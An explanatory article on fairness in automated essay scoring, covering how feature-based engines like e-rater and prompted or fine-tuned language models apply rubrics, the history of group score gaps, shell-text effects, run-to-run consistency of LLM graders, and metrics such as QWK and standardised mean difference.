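# Fairness and Uniform Rubric Application in Automated Scoring

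## How a machine scores an essay against a rubric

Automated scoring uses software instead of trained people to mark essays, short written answers and recorded speech. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2020), in *Digital Module 18*, an introductory course for test specialists, define it as scoring open-ended answers "by mimicking human scoring". In 1966 Ellis Page described Project Essay Grade (PEG), which predicted an essay's score from surface properties such as word counts and sentence length. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, trace the development of automated scoring from PEG to current language models. According to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, e-rater became the first engine to score essays in a large test used for admission decisions when it was applied to the GMAT for business schools in 1999. It was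 built by the American non-profit ETS (Educational Testing Service).

The fairness question is whether two people who write equally well, by the scoring guide's standard, receive the same score when they differ in first language, dialect, race or level of English. The answer depends a good deal on how the software uses the guide, and some scoring programs don't use it directly.

### The rubric and the people who apply it

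Every test has a construct, the ability it is meant to measure. For the writing section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) lists supporting ideas with reasons and examples, keeping a discussion focused, and controlling "the elements of standard written English". The construct does not include knowledge of any particular subject. It is therefore fair for a grammatical error to lower a GRE writing score, but the same error should not lower the score on a science test whose construct is knowledge of science.

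A rubric turns the construct into a written guide to which qualities of a response earn which score. The TOEFL iBT, ETS's English test for people who learned another language first, includes a task in which the test taker contributes to an online class discussion. Raters give the whole response one score from 0 to 5, which makes the rubric holistic; an analytic rubric would call for a separate mark on each quality. Manna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual*, print it in full. Three of its six levels read in part:

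| Quality | Score 5 | Score 3 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "Relevant and well-elaborated explanations" | an explanation or example "may be missing, unclear or irrelevant" | "few or no coherent ideas" |
| Range of language | "precise, idiomatic word choice" | "Some variety in syntactic structures" | "Severely limited range" |
| Errors | "Almost no lexical or grammatical errors" | "Some noticeable lexical and grammatical errors" | "Serious and frequent errors" |

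Words like "some" and "noticeable" do not determine a score by themselves, and the rubric has no rule for weighing a good example against a missing article. Raters learn much of what the wording leaves open through training. ETS's raters, mostly experienced language teachers, study sample responses with notes explaining each score, then take a certification test. At the start of every session, they must also pass a calibration test on the task they will score, and supervisors monitor their scores in real time. People who learned English as a second language may serve as raters if they pass the same certification test.

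Raters still make errors, and Zhang lists the familiar ones. Some raters are harsher than others, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some let one quality influence their judgement of the whole essay. Standards also drift over time. An essay can seem better or worse depending on the one before it. Raters may also be influenced by stereotypes about the group they think the writer belongs to.

Measurement specialists define a response's true score as the average it would receive from very many qualified raters. Any single human score is the true score plus an error. If the errors of two raters are independent, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error, which is the main reason for scoring essays twice. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) describes how ETS scored TOEFL essays in 2006 and 2007. At least two raters scored each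 essay on a five-point scale. ETS averaged their scores if they were no more than a point apart and brought in a third rater if the gap was larger.

Averaging raters' scores can leave unfair penalties in place because it removes only the errors on which raters differ. If nearly all raters mark down a certain turn of phrase more than the rubric warrants, that penalty stays in the average and becomes part of the true score.

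### One essay, three kinds of scorer

Suppose a test taker writes a short post in the class discussion arguing that cities should close their centres to cars. The claim is clear, the example from the writer's home town is apt, and the vocabulary is plain, but several articles are missing ("mayor closed road"). One human rater gives the post a 4 and another gives it a 3 because they weigh the example and the errors differently.

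A feature-based engine begins by measuring properties of the text. ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* page lists vocabulary measures, the proportion of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and scores for organisation and development, among other features. Each has a weight, and the engine adds up the weighted features. A toy version, with every feature in standard deviations from the average essay, might be:

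predicted score = 3.4 + 0.4 × development + 0.2 × vocabulary − 0.3 × errors

The post is somewhat short and plain (−0.5 on development and −0.5 on vocabulary) and has more errors than usual (+1), so its score is 3.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 2.8, which rounds to 3. The formula has no term for how apt the example is, so aptness affects the score only to the extent that it changes something the engine measures.

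To set the weights, developers take a large set of essays that people have already scored and, in the simplest method, choose the weights that minimise the squared differences between predicted and human scores. The engine then applies the same formula to every new essay. *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?*, from the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, lists weights of 32% for organisation, 29% for development and 7% for grammar for the 2010 TOEFL essay task. ETS has since adjusted the engine.

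The rubric guides developers in choosing which features to measure. Manna and colleagues match its phrases to measurements in the current TOEFL engine. For "relevant and well-elaborated explanations", these include the number of sentences, the coherence of the text and its similarity to the question. Such measurements work as long as they correlate with the quality the rubric describes, but that correlation can fail. In June 2026 ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing* reported that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. The essays were strong on language features even where their ideas were thin, and e-rater had learned from human writing, in which good language and good argument usually occur together.

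Some feature-based engines no longer use a plain weighted sum. According to Huang and Wilson, PEG now feeds more than 800 linguistic features into a deep-learning model, so no one can read its weights off a list, as one can with the toy formula.

A language model can be fine-tuned to score essays without a list of features. Gayed started with Gemma-3-27B-it, an open-weight model from Google, and trained it further on 480 TOEFL essays. Each training example contained the full rubric, the essay question, the essay, and the desired output, which was only the human raters' score, such as 3.5. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones, to make the model more likely to output the human score. Given the post about cars, the model returns only a number, because its training examples included no reasons for the scores.

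Gayed's examples included the rubric, but training rewarded the model for matching the human score, whether or not that score followed from the rubric's words. If the raters had consistently taken off half a point for missing articles, beyond anything the rubric warrants, the model would have come closer to its target by learning to do the same. The same is true of the weights in a feature-based engine. Both kinds of scorer learn to predict human raters' scores, so they follow the rubric only to the extent that the raters did.

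A prompted language model is a general model that has not been trained on the test's scored essays. The tester sends it the rubric and the essay and asks for a score. It is the only one of the three methods that uses the rubric's words as instructions, though the model may not follow them. Huang and Wilson tested this method on 541 informative essays by American third and fourth graders, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Their basic prompt contained the scoring instructions, the essay task, the rubric and a request to reason step by step. A second version also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knew how children of that age write, and a third added five sample essays with their scores.

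The additions made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o rose from 0.46 with the basic prompt to 0.72 with the fullest one, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.30 to 0.69. PEG reached 0.76. The exact figures will have dated, since these models are from 2024–25, but the pattern is still informative. With only the rubric's text, the models applied a standard noticeably different from the raters', much as an untrained person might. A handful of human scores helped close the gap, so a model prompted with scored examples is no longer working from the rubric's text alone.

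### What agreement figures measure

Test makers judge a scorer chiefly by its agreement with human raters. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the percentage of responses to which both give the same score. ACT, which runs an American college admissions test, requires at least 60% exact agreement between any two raters, human or computer. Exact agreement depends heavily on how many points the scale has. In Huang and Wilson's study, pupils could receive 6 to 30 points, and two trained humans gave the same score to only 28% of the essays they both scored.

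Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the measure behind the figures for GPT-4o and PEG, takes account of the size of each disagreement. It squares the gap between the two scores, so that a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one, and compares the average with what chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores of each essay) ÷ (average squared gap when every human score is paired with every machine score)

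A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Huang and Wilson's two human raters reached 0.91 on this measure, although only 57 essays had a second human score.

The following invented test has 100 test takers, 90 from a large group and 10 from a small one. Each row gives a combination of scores and the number of people who received it.

| Human score | Machine score | Large group | Small group |
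|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The human and machine scores match for 82 of the 100 people and differ by one point for the other 18. The average squared gap is therefore 0.18, compared with 1.67 when every human score is paired with every machine score, so quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − 0.18/1.67, or 0.89. That is good agreement by the standards of most testing programmes. Within the small group, however, exact agreement is 20% and QWK is 0.38. The machine scored eight of the group's ten members one point too low, but the group is too small to lower the overall figures much.

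Real data show a milder version. In Huang and Wilson's study, PEG's QWK was 0.76 overall, 0.80 for pupils whose first language was English or who had already mastered it, and 0.69 for English learners, whom the school classified as still acquiring the language. Such a gap is a reason to look further, but it does not prove bias, because QWK falls when a group's scores lie close together, even if the machine's errors are no larger. Checking whether the machine scored a group too high or too low requires other measures, such as the standardised mean difference.

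Measured agreement also depends on which human scores the machine is compared with. In ETS's evaluation of the current TOEFL engines, machine scores for writing correlated at 0.86 with the average of two human raters, while the two humans correlated at 0.85 with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the engine, because an average of two raters contains less error than either rater alone. For speaking, the correlations were 0.89 for the engine and 0.96 for the humans.

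### How a machine score enters the result

The harm a biased engine does depends on how the test uses its score. Suppose an engine scores one group 0.4 points too low and human raters score the group correctly.

If the machine score is the only score, the full 0.4 affects the test taker's result. For example, AI scores all answers on the Duolingo English Test, which universities accept as evidence of English, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026). The company trained its writing and speaking scorers on thousands of human-scored responses and reports that they agree with humans about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two humans agree with each other.

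Averaging the machine score with one human score cuts the error to 0.2. Zhang describes variants that give more weight to either the machine or the human score, and programmes usually call in another human when the two scores differ too much. In the Praxis Core writing test, which American states use for entry to teacher training, a human reader and e-rater both score each essay, according to ETS's *Understanding Your Scores* for 2025–26. Under the rule in the 2024–25 edition, ETS adds the two scores if they agree, which is equivalent to averaging them. *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) records that ACT's engine, CRASE, has supplied one of the two rater scores on its international writing test since October 2022 and on the national online test since December 2023. ACT planned to start using a further method, "confidence scoring", in April 2026 for selected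 essays in the national online test.

When an automated score is used only as a check, only human scores count toward the result, and the essay goes to another human if the human and automated scores differ widely. Bias in the engine therefore affects who gets a second reading. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the engine in a GRE simulation, as though it had learned from a weaker group of test takers, and found that between 5% and 8% more essays needed adjudication. The GRE used e-rater as a check in 2013. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* now tells test takers only that their essays receive an e-rater score, not how it is combined with human scores, so it is unclear whether the GRE still uses it as a check.

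In the fourth arrangement, the machine does most of the scoring and humans score a sample. ETS adopted it for the TOEFL iBT in January 2026, and Texas uses a similar arrangement for its STAAR school examinations. ETS's engine scores the written and spoken responses. Human raters take over where the engine's confidence is low, and they regularly review a random sample of the rest. Manna and colleagues also write that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, but they don't make clear whether the engine counts as a rater. According to TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, every response had both a human and a machine score before the change.

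Sending doubtful cases to humans uses their time well but protects only weakly against group bias, because an engine can score a whole group 0.4 points too low with high confidence in every case. Only the random sample would then reveal the error, and it would contain few responses from a small group.

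## What it means to apply a rubric uniformly

An engine that scores a whole group 0.4 points too low still runs the same calculation on every essay. Whether that counts as applying the rubric uniformly depends on what "uniformly" means, and there are at least three candidates:

- Same procedure: the scorer takes the same steps with every response.
- Equal scores for equal work: two responses that match in the qualities the rubric names receive the same score.
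- Same meaning: a given score reflects the same level of ability in every group of test takers.

Scoring every essay by the same procedure does not guarantee equal scores for equal work. A program that awarded one point for every 50 words, up to six points, would treat every essay identically. But it would give a 3 to a writer who makes a complete argument in 150 words and a 6 to a writer who needs 300 words to make the same argument equally well. If the rubric doesn't mention length, the program is consistently applying a different rubric.

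Equal scores for equal work can still mean different things. Suppose a science test asks why ice floats, in one long sentence with two subordinate clauses. A pupil who is still learning English understands density but misreads the question and explains why ice melts. A fluent pupil who never understood density gives an equally poor answer. Under the rubric, even a perfect scorer would give both answers 0 out of 3, although the first pupil understands the science and was only confused by the wording. If this happens often, English learners with low scores will know more science, on average, than other pupils with the same scores. Better scoring cannot fix this, because the problem is in how the question is worded.

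### What the professional standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists issued jointly in 2014, define fairness in terms of what scores mean. A fair test responds to people's characteristics and to the testing situation so that its scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. It must measure the same construct in everyone, its scores must "have the same meaning for all individuals in the intended population", and it must not help or hurt people because of characteristics irrelevant to the construct.

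Under the Standards, a rubric is applied uniformly when scores mean the same thing for every test taker. Their ban on irrelevant advantages also requires equal scores for equal work, since a scorer that marks down a dialect on a science test lets something irrelevant affect the score. Following the same procedure with everyone is not enough to meet either requirement.

The 2014 edition also made test developers more responsible for fairness. According to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, the 1999 edition gave them little responsibility for it beyond the customary technical work, while the 2014 edition made fairness a foundation of testing alongside validity and reliability. A company that supplies a scoring engine can no longer leave fairness entirely to the school or university that uses the scores.

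In its guidelines for reviewing test content, ETS considers content that is irrelevant to a test's purpose invalid, but unfair only if it affects some people more than others. By the same reasoning, an engine that rewards length when the rubric does not is a poor scorer for everyone, and it is also unfair if some groups write longer essays than other groups at the same level of quality.

### The e-rater studies

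E-rater is the best-documented case because ETS researchers compared its scores with human scores group by group for about two decades. The versions they studied are now old, so the studies are best read as history. They also used human scores as the standard, so a gap shows that the engine and the raters scored a group differently, but not which of them departed from the rubric.

In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999), Burstein and Chodorow examined 1,138 essays on two questions from the Test of Written English, a TOEFL essay test scored from 1 to 6. They had fitted a separate version of e-rater to each question using 255 other essays, about three-quarters of them by people who had learned English as a second language. On average, e-rater scored Spanish speakers 0.26 points lower than human raters did on one question and 0.38 points lower on the other. It scored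 Arabic speakers about 0.15 points lower on each question, and Chinese speakers 0.03 and 0.12 points higher.

Burstein and Chodorow found that these differences between language groups were statistically significant but called them small, noting that they did not produce significant differences in agreement. They counted two scores as agreeing if they matched or were one point apart, which was true of 92% of the essays. This measure is forgiving, since giving every essay a 4 would have produced 84% agreement. The shortfall for Spanish speakers was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation on one question and half a standard deviation on the other, well above the 0.10 that ETS later used as a warning level for groups.

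ETS applied that warning level when it prepared e-rater for the GRE. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, summarise an evaluation of more than 750,000 essays written in 2006 and 2007. The GRE then had an "issue" task, in which test takers argued for their own position, and an "argument" task, in which they criticised someone else's reasoning. Across all test takers, average human and machine scores differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. But machine scores were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human scores for test takers in China on issue essays, and up to 0.18 lower for African Americans on argument essays. These gaps led ETS to use e-rater only to check human scores.

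Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, a summary of their 2012 work, examined these groups more closely using about 3,000 essays for each task. Most groups received nearly identical averages from humans and e-rater. For every American gender and ethnic group, e-rater predicted one human rater's score on an issue essay better than a second human rater did. Test takers from mainland China were the main exception. Later data from 2009 and 2010 showed the same 0.45-point gap on issue essays among 4,005 test takers in China. The following table gives the averages, with the two questions from the 1999 study combined.

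| Essays | Group | Human average | Machine average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Written English, 1999 study | Arabic speakers | 3.84 | 3.69 |
| | Chinese speakers | 4.01 | 4.08 |
| | Spanish speakers | 4.02 | 3.69 |
| GRE, 2012 study | Mainland China, issue | 3.29 | 3.74 |
| | African Americans, argument | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| GRE, 2009–10 data | Mainland China, issue | 2.96 | 3.41 |
| | India, issue | 2.99 | 3.06 |
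| | Taiwan, issue | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| | African Americans, issue | 3.53 | 3.46 |

The GRE data group people by the country of the test centre, so they include no separate figure for Hindi speakers. On issue essays, the machine scored test takers in India 0.09 standard deviations higher than the human raters did, just inside the warning level, and scored African Americans lower by the same amount. On argument essays, it scored both African Americans and test takers in Taiwan lower than the human raters did, by more than the warning level.

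Mainland China and Taiwan share a language, so Bridgeman and his co-authors concluded that the contrast between them probably had a cultural cause. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of general, grammatically correct text. Human raters had instructions to mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not reliably recognise it. The gap was also smaller on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to use because the writer must respond to a particular piece of reasoning.

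That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was indirect, and results from another test complicate the contrast with Taiwan. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes a 2012 study in which e-rater inflated TOEFL scores for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea as well as mainland China.

### How shell text beats a better essay

Shell text consists of memorised, reusable sentences, such as "While this multifaceted question has provoked considerable controversy, a careful examination of the underlying factors yields a more nuanced conclusion." This sentence could appear in a response to almost any question without helping to answer it. It also has no errors, contains several uncommon words, and looks like part of an organised essay.

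ETS researchers examined the features of the essays in the 2009–10 data to find out why human and machine scores differed. Issue essays from China were longer than average and contained more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but scored higher on organisation and sophisticated vocabulary. Five expert raters then rescored 403 of the essays on which humans and e-rater had disagreed most. Of these, 90 were issue essays from China, and the rest were argument essays by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test takers. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's volume, e-rater penalised language errors too lightly and gave too much credit for length and sometimes too little for content.

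The full report, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), traces the score differences to how human raters and e-rater combine the features of an essay. Raters appeared to use conditional rules, such as "if the essay doesn't address the question, it can't score above 2, however well it reads". E-rater uses a weighted sum, so a high value on one feature can always make up for a low value on another.

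Two invented essays show the effect. One answers the question directly in plain, fairly brief prose. The other is mostly shell text, with a few sentences about the topic that contain errors. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the average essay, which scores 3.5 out of 6.

| Feature | Weight | Direct answer | Shell essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Development | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
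| Vocabulary | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Errors | −0.3 | 0 | +1 |

direct answer = 3.5 − 0.25 + 0 − 0.15 − 0 = 3.1

shell essay = 3.5 + 0.75 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 4.45

The direct answer gets a 3 and the shell essay a 4. A rater who uses the conditional rule might give the direct answer a 4 and the shell essay a 2.

Adding a measure of content only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the new feature works perfectly and puts the direct answer at +1 and the shell essay at −2. With a weight of 0.3, the scores become 3.4 and 3.85, so the shell essay still scores higher. At 0.45, the two essays tie at 3.55. Lowering the shell essay's score to the rater's 2 would require a weight of about 1.2, and then an ordinary difference of one standard deviation in content would move any essay by more than a point on a six-point scale. Capping the score works better, provided the software can detect when the cap should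 apply. ETS had screens for essays that were irrelevant, repetitive or of an unusual length, and they caught 96% of the issue essays that human raters had given a 0. An essay with a few relevant sentences inside a memorised frame is much harder to catch.

No feature in the example measures length directly. E-rater's designers left length out in the 1990s because the scoring guides did not mention it. But the later version measured organisation by counting the parts of an essay's structure, such as its main points, and development by the average length of those parts. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay, so length still affected the score.

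In this example, both essays go through the same procedure, but their scores do not reflect the qualities in the rubric. If coaching schools teach shell text to many people in one group and few in another, the group averages also shift, and a score of 4 no longer means the same thing in both groups. Undervaluing content would put writers who make good points briefly and plainly at a disadvantage. This may partly explain why e-rater scored argument essays by African American and Taiwanese test takers lower than humans did, although the evidence for this explanation is weaker than for length.

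Human raters seem to have resisted shell text fairly well. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues ran a program that detects shell text on more than 200,000 GRE essays and had a selection rescored. They found no evidence that shell text had affected the original human scores. However, the rescored essays received lower scores than before, so the raters' standard had become stricter between the two occasions.

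Ramineni and Williamson set out to propose hypotheses about whether the differences between human and e-rater scores came from faults in e-rater, in human scoring or in both, and they found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced the raters. A rater who applies a cap too readily, giving a 2 to any essay with a familiar opening, would also create a gap between human and machine scores. Even a flawless rater cannot fully ensure that equal scores mean the same thing when test takers memorise text. If a test taker has memorised a good, relevant passage, the text deserves a high score under the rubric, although the writer may not be able to produce another like it. For this reason, ETS also developed software that checks for close similarities between different people's essays.

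### Whether machines are at least consistent

Defenders of automated scoring can argue that a machine does not get tired or change its standard during the day. This is true of fixed software such as a feature-based engine, which gives the same text the same score every time until somebody changes the program.

This steadiness has practical value. Wendler and Bridgeman's volume describes a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The researchers used scores from one occasion to predict each person's human score on the other. With one human rater per essay, the prediction came within half a point for 72.9% of people. Adding a second human rater raised the figure to 76.6%, while adding e-rater instead raised it to 77.7%. For test takers as a whole, the engine was as useful as a second human rater. These overall figures do not show whether the same was true within each group.

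Prompted language models are less consistent. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, which should make the output repeatable. On hosted services the output often still varies, because the provider processes many users' requests together and small differences in the computation can change which piece is most probable.

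How consistently a model marks the same work depends on the task. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, repeatedly marked the same physics work with DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature zero. On 1,151 structured questions, most worth only one or two marks, about nine in ten answers got the same mark on all five runs. On 60 scripts of five essays each, no script got the same total on all six runs. A script's total typically varied by about 3 marks out of 100, and in some cases by as much as 15.

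*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had four OpenAI models grade the programming notebooks of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which could run at temperature zero, graded much more consistently than GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded each project three times, and the three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average.

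| Work marked | Model | Runs | Same score every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured physics questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 89–93% |
| Single physics essays, out of 20 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | about 10% |
| Programming notebooks | GPT-4.1 | 5 | 65% |
| Programming notebooks | GPT-5 | 5 | 13% |
| Data science projects | seven models | 3 | 12% |

These figures vary partly because an exact repeat is less likely on a scale with more possible scores. Small changes in score may also have no practical effect. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 examination scripts four times, and 94.7% of the candidates got the same pass or fail result every time. For the other 23 candidates, the result depended on the run.

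Matching human consistency is a low standard on some of these tasks. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, three human markers agreed unanimously on only 77% of the structured questions, while the model repeated its mark exactly on a larger share. The human markers' essay rankings were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.05), whereas the model's rankings correlated at 0.82 or more from run to run. A student's ranking would have depended more on which human marked the essay than on which run of the model did.

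But a model can give the same score repeatedly and still be wrong. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between repeated scores from the same model was 0.89 to 0.97, while agreement with human raters was 0.56 to 0.75. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), writing from a company that sells AI-assisted assessment, report in *The black box of AI assessment* that its AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do. They also point out that a system that measured only essay length, like the word-counting program at the start of this section, would be highly reproducible.

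Larger changes come from replacing one model with another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models each score 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance examination, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest model's, although all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points for the same essays, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. These models are no longer the newest, but providers still replace models often. During the study, one provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account. A testing programme that lost access to a model this way could not rerun the original scorer if a candidate appealed.

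The wording of the rubric matters too. Sunkavalli reworded the instructions without intending to change their meaning and checked whether the models kept the same order from harshest to most lenient. The order largely held in Portuguese, but in English, on essays by American pupils, about one pair of models in five changed places. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also made some models harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations.

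Trained people are far more consistent than models in how harshly they score. On the four sets of American essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the extremes of 11 models will naturally be further apart than two people. After allowing for that, Sunkavalli still found that the models' harshness was 8 to 15 times as variable as the raters'. The raters had trained on a common standard, while the models had received only written instructions.

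Random variation between runs is unfair to a candidate who gets an unlucky run, but it largely cancels out in a group average. If each script's total varies by 3 marks, the average of 100 scripts varies by only about 0.3, provided the variations are independent. But a change of model shifts the scores of everyone marked after it in the same direction. If one country's candidates sit the test before the change and another's afterwards, a shift like the one between the two Sonnet versions would look like a difference in ability between the countries.

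The choice of model may also affect weaker writers' scores more. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026), three OpenAI models scored 1,200 statements from applicants to an undergraduate research programme. On average, the three models' totals differed by about 2 points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or above, and by at least 4 points for those it scored below 10. If the same pattern held in a language test, the choice of model would most affect the scores of the least proficient test-takers.

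## Measuring score differences between groups

A gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself show that a scorer is biased. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) examined recorded answers from a test of spoken English scored from 1 to 4. Trained human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. German is more closely related to English than Japanese is, so much of this gap may reflect how well the two groups spoke. Similarly, according to *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017), people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have a fair advantage on an English test, because the advantage is relevant to the construct being tested, understanding English.

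Equal average scores between groups do not show that an automated scorer is fair. A program that scored every answer at random would give German and Japanese test takers similar averages, but it would ignore how well they spoke. Johnson and McCaffrey, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), reject equal averages as a definition of fairness for this reason. If groups differ in the ability a test measures, forcing their averages to match is unfair to the stronger group.

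Researchers compare machine and human scores for the same responses, one group at a time, to see whether the machine gives a group higher or lower scores than humans do.

### Three ways to compare machine and human scores

The most common measure is the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD for a group = (group's average machine score − group's average human score) ÷ standard deviation

A positive standardized mean difference (SMD) means the machine scores were higher on average than the human scores. Some reports subtract the other way round, so the sign needs checking. Studies also differ in which standard deviation they use. Some use that of the human scores, and others use a pooled value, the square root of the average of the human and machine variances. The choice can matter for a group whose scores lie close together. A difference of 0.08 points gives an SMD of 0.08 if the standard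 deviation is 1, but 0.11 if it is 0.7.

Suppose a test has two groups of equal size, and scores in each have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Human average | Machine average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.5 | 3.6 | +0.10 |
| Group B | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.10 |
| Everyone | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |

The overall SMD is zero, but the gap between the groups has grown by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7 points. If the pass mark is 4 and scores follow a bell curve, replacing the human scores with machine scores raises group A's pass rate from 31% to 34% and lowers group B's from 16% to 14%.

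An overall SMD of zero is weak evidence of fairness because the usual way of building an engine almost guarantees it. If the weights are chosen to minimise squared error and the formula includes a constant, the average error across the training essays is exactly zero, even if the engine scores some groups too high and others too low. Some validation studies still report only overall figures. LanguageCert, which runs English tests, left group-level effects out of the first phase of validating its automated writing scorer and described that phase as a foundation for later ones.

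Two other measures each summarise all the groups in a single number. Both use regression on the error for each response (the machine score minus the human score) to find R², the proportion of the variation in errors that group membership explains. R² ranges from 0 to 1.

overall score accuracy = R² when group membership predicts the squared error

overall score difference = R² when group membership predicts the error itself

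When group membership is the only predictor, R² is the variance of the groups' average errors, weighted by group size, divided by the variance of all the errors. In the example, the average errors are +0.1 and −0.1, so their variance is 0.01. If the standard deviation of all the errors is 0.5, their variance is 0.25, and the overall score difference is 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 4%. The overall score difference can therefore be only 4% when the gap has increased by 40%.

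Overall score accuracy would not detect the problem. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so if errors vary equally within the two groups, the average squared error is the same in both. The measure instead shows whether the machine is less precise for one group than for another.

Studies also differ in whether they use signed or absolute errors. Loukina and her co-authors define the overall score difference with signed errors. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) does the same but adds a measure based on absolute errors, which treats a score one point too high the same as a score one point too low. Signed errors can cancel within a group. If a machine scores half of a group one point too high and the other half one point too low, the average signed error is zero, while the average absolute error is one point. Absolute errors don't show whether scores are too high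 or too low. If every response from group A were 0.1 too high and every response from group B 0.1 too low, both groups would have an average absolute error of 0.1, so the measure would show no difference between them.

Like overall agreement figures, both R² measures give little weight to small groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of test takers, its average error is 0.4 points lower than everyone else's, and the spread of errors is the same as before. The overall score difference is then 3%, less than in the example with groups A and B, even though members of the small group lose far more on average. A single summary figure therefore cannot replace reporting each group's average error.

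These measures remain standard, and *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) uses them to compare three models. In *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (2021), Litman, Zhang and colleagues applied three definitions of fairness to feature-based, neural and hybrid scorers of upper elementary pupils' writing. They found that different models had different types of bias, involving gender, race and socioeconomic status.

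### How an accurate scorer can fail

A group's SMD can exceed the usual limit even if the scorer has no information about the group. Loukina and her co-authors showed this with simulated scorers, using 26,710 responses from equal numbers of speakers of six languages. They treated the human scores as correct and built four scorers. The first added a little random noise to the human score, and the second added more. The third used only the test taker's native country and the country where the test took place. The fourth used a random number.

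The variant of the standardized mean difference (SMD) used for this test is calculated by converting the human scores and the machine scores separately into standard deviations from their own averages, then subtracting one from the other. The last two columns show how much of the variation in errors the test taker's first language explained.

| Simulated scorer | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German | SMD, Japanese | Overall score difference | Overall score accuracy |
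|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score, little noise | 0.97 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 1.2% | not significant |
| Human score, more noise | 0.83 | −0.13 | +0.11 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Country only | 0.44 | +0.93 | −0.70 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Random number | 0 | −0.78 | +0.63 | 18.9% | 2.0% |

The second scorer is fairly accurate and knows nothing about anyone's language, but it would fail a limit of 0.10 for both German and Japanese speakers. The cause is the noise. A noisy score carries less information about a response, so the scores of a group far from the average move towards it. In this variant of the SMD, the expected shift for a scorer with no information about groups is:

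SMD ≈ −(1 − correlation with human scores) × group's distance from the average

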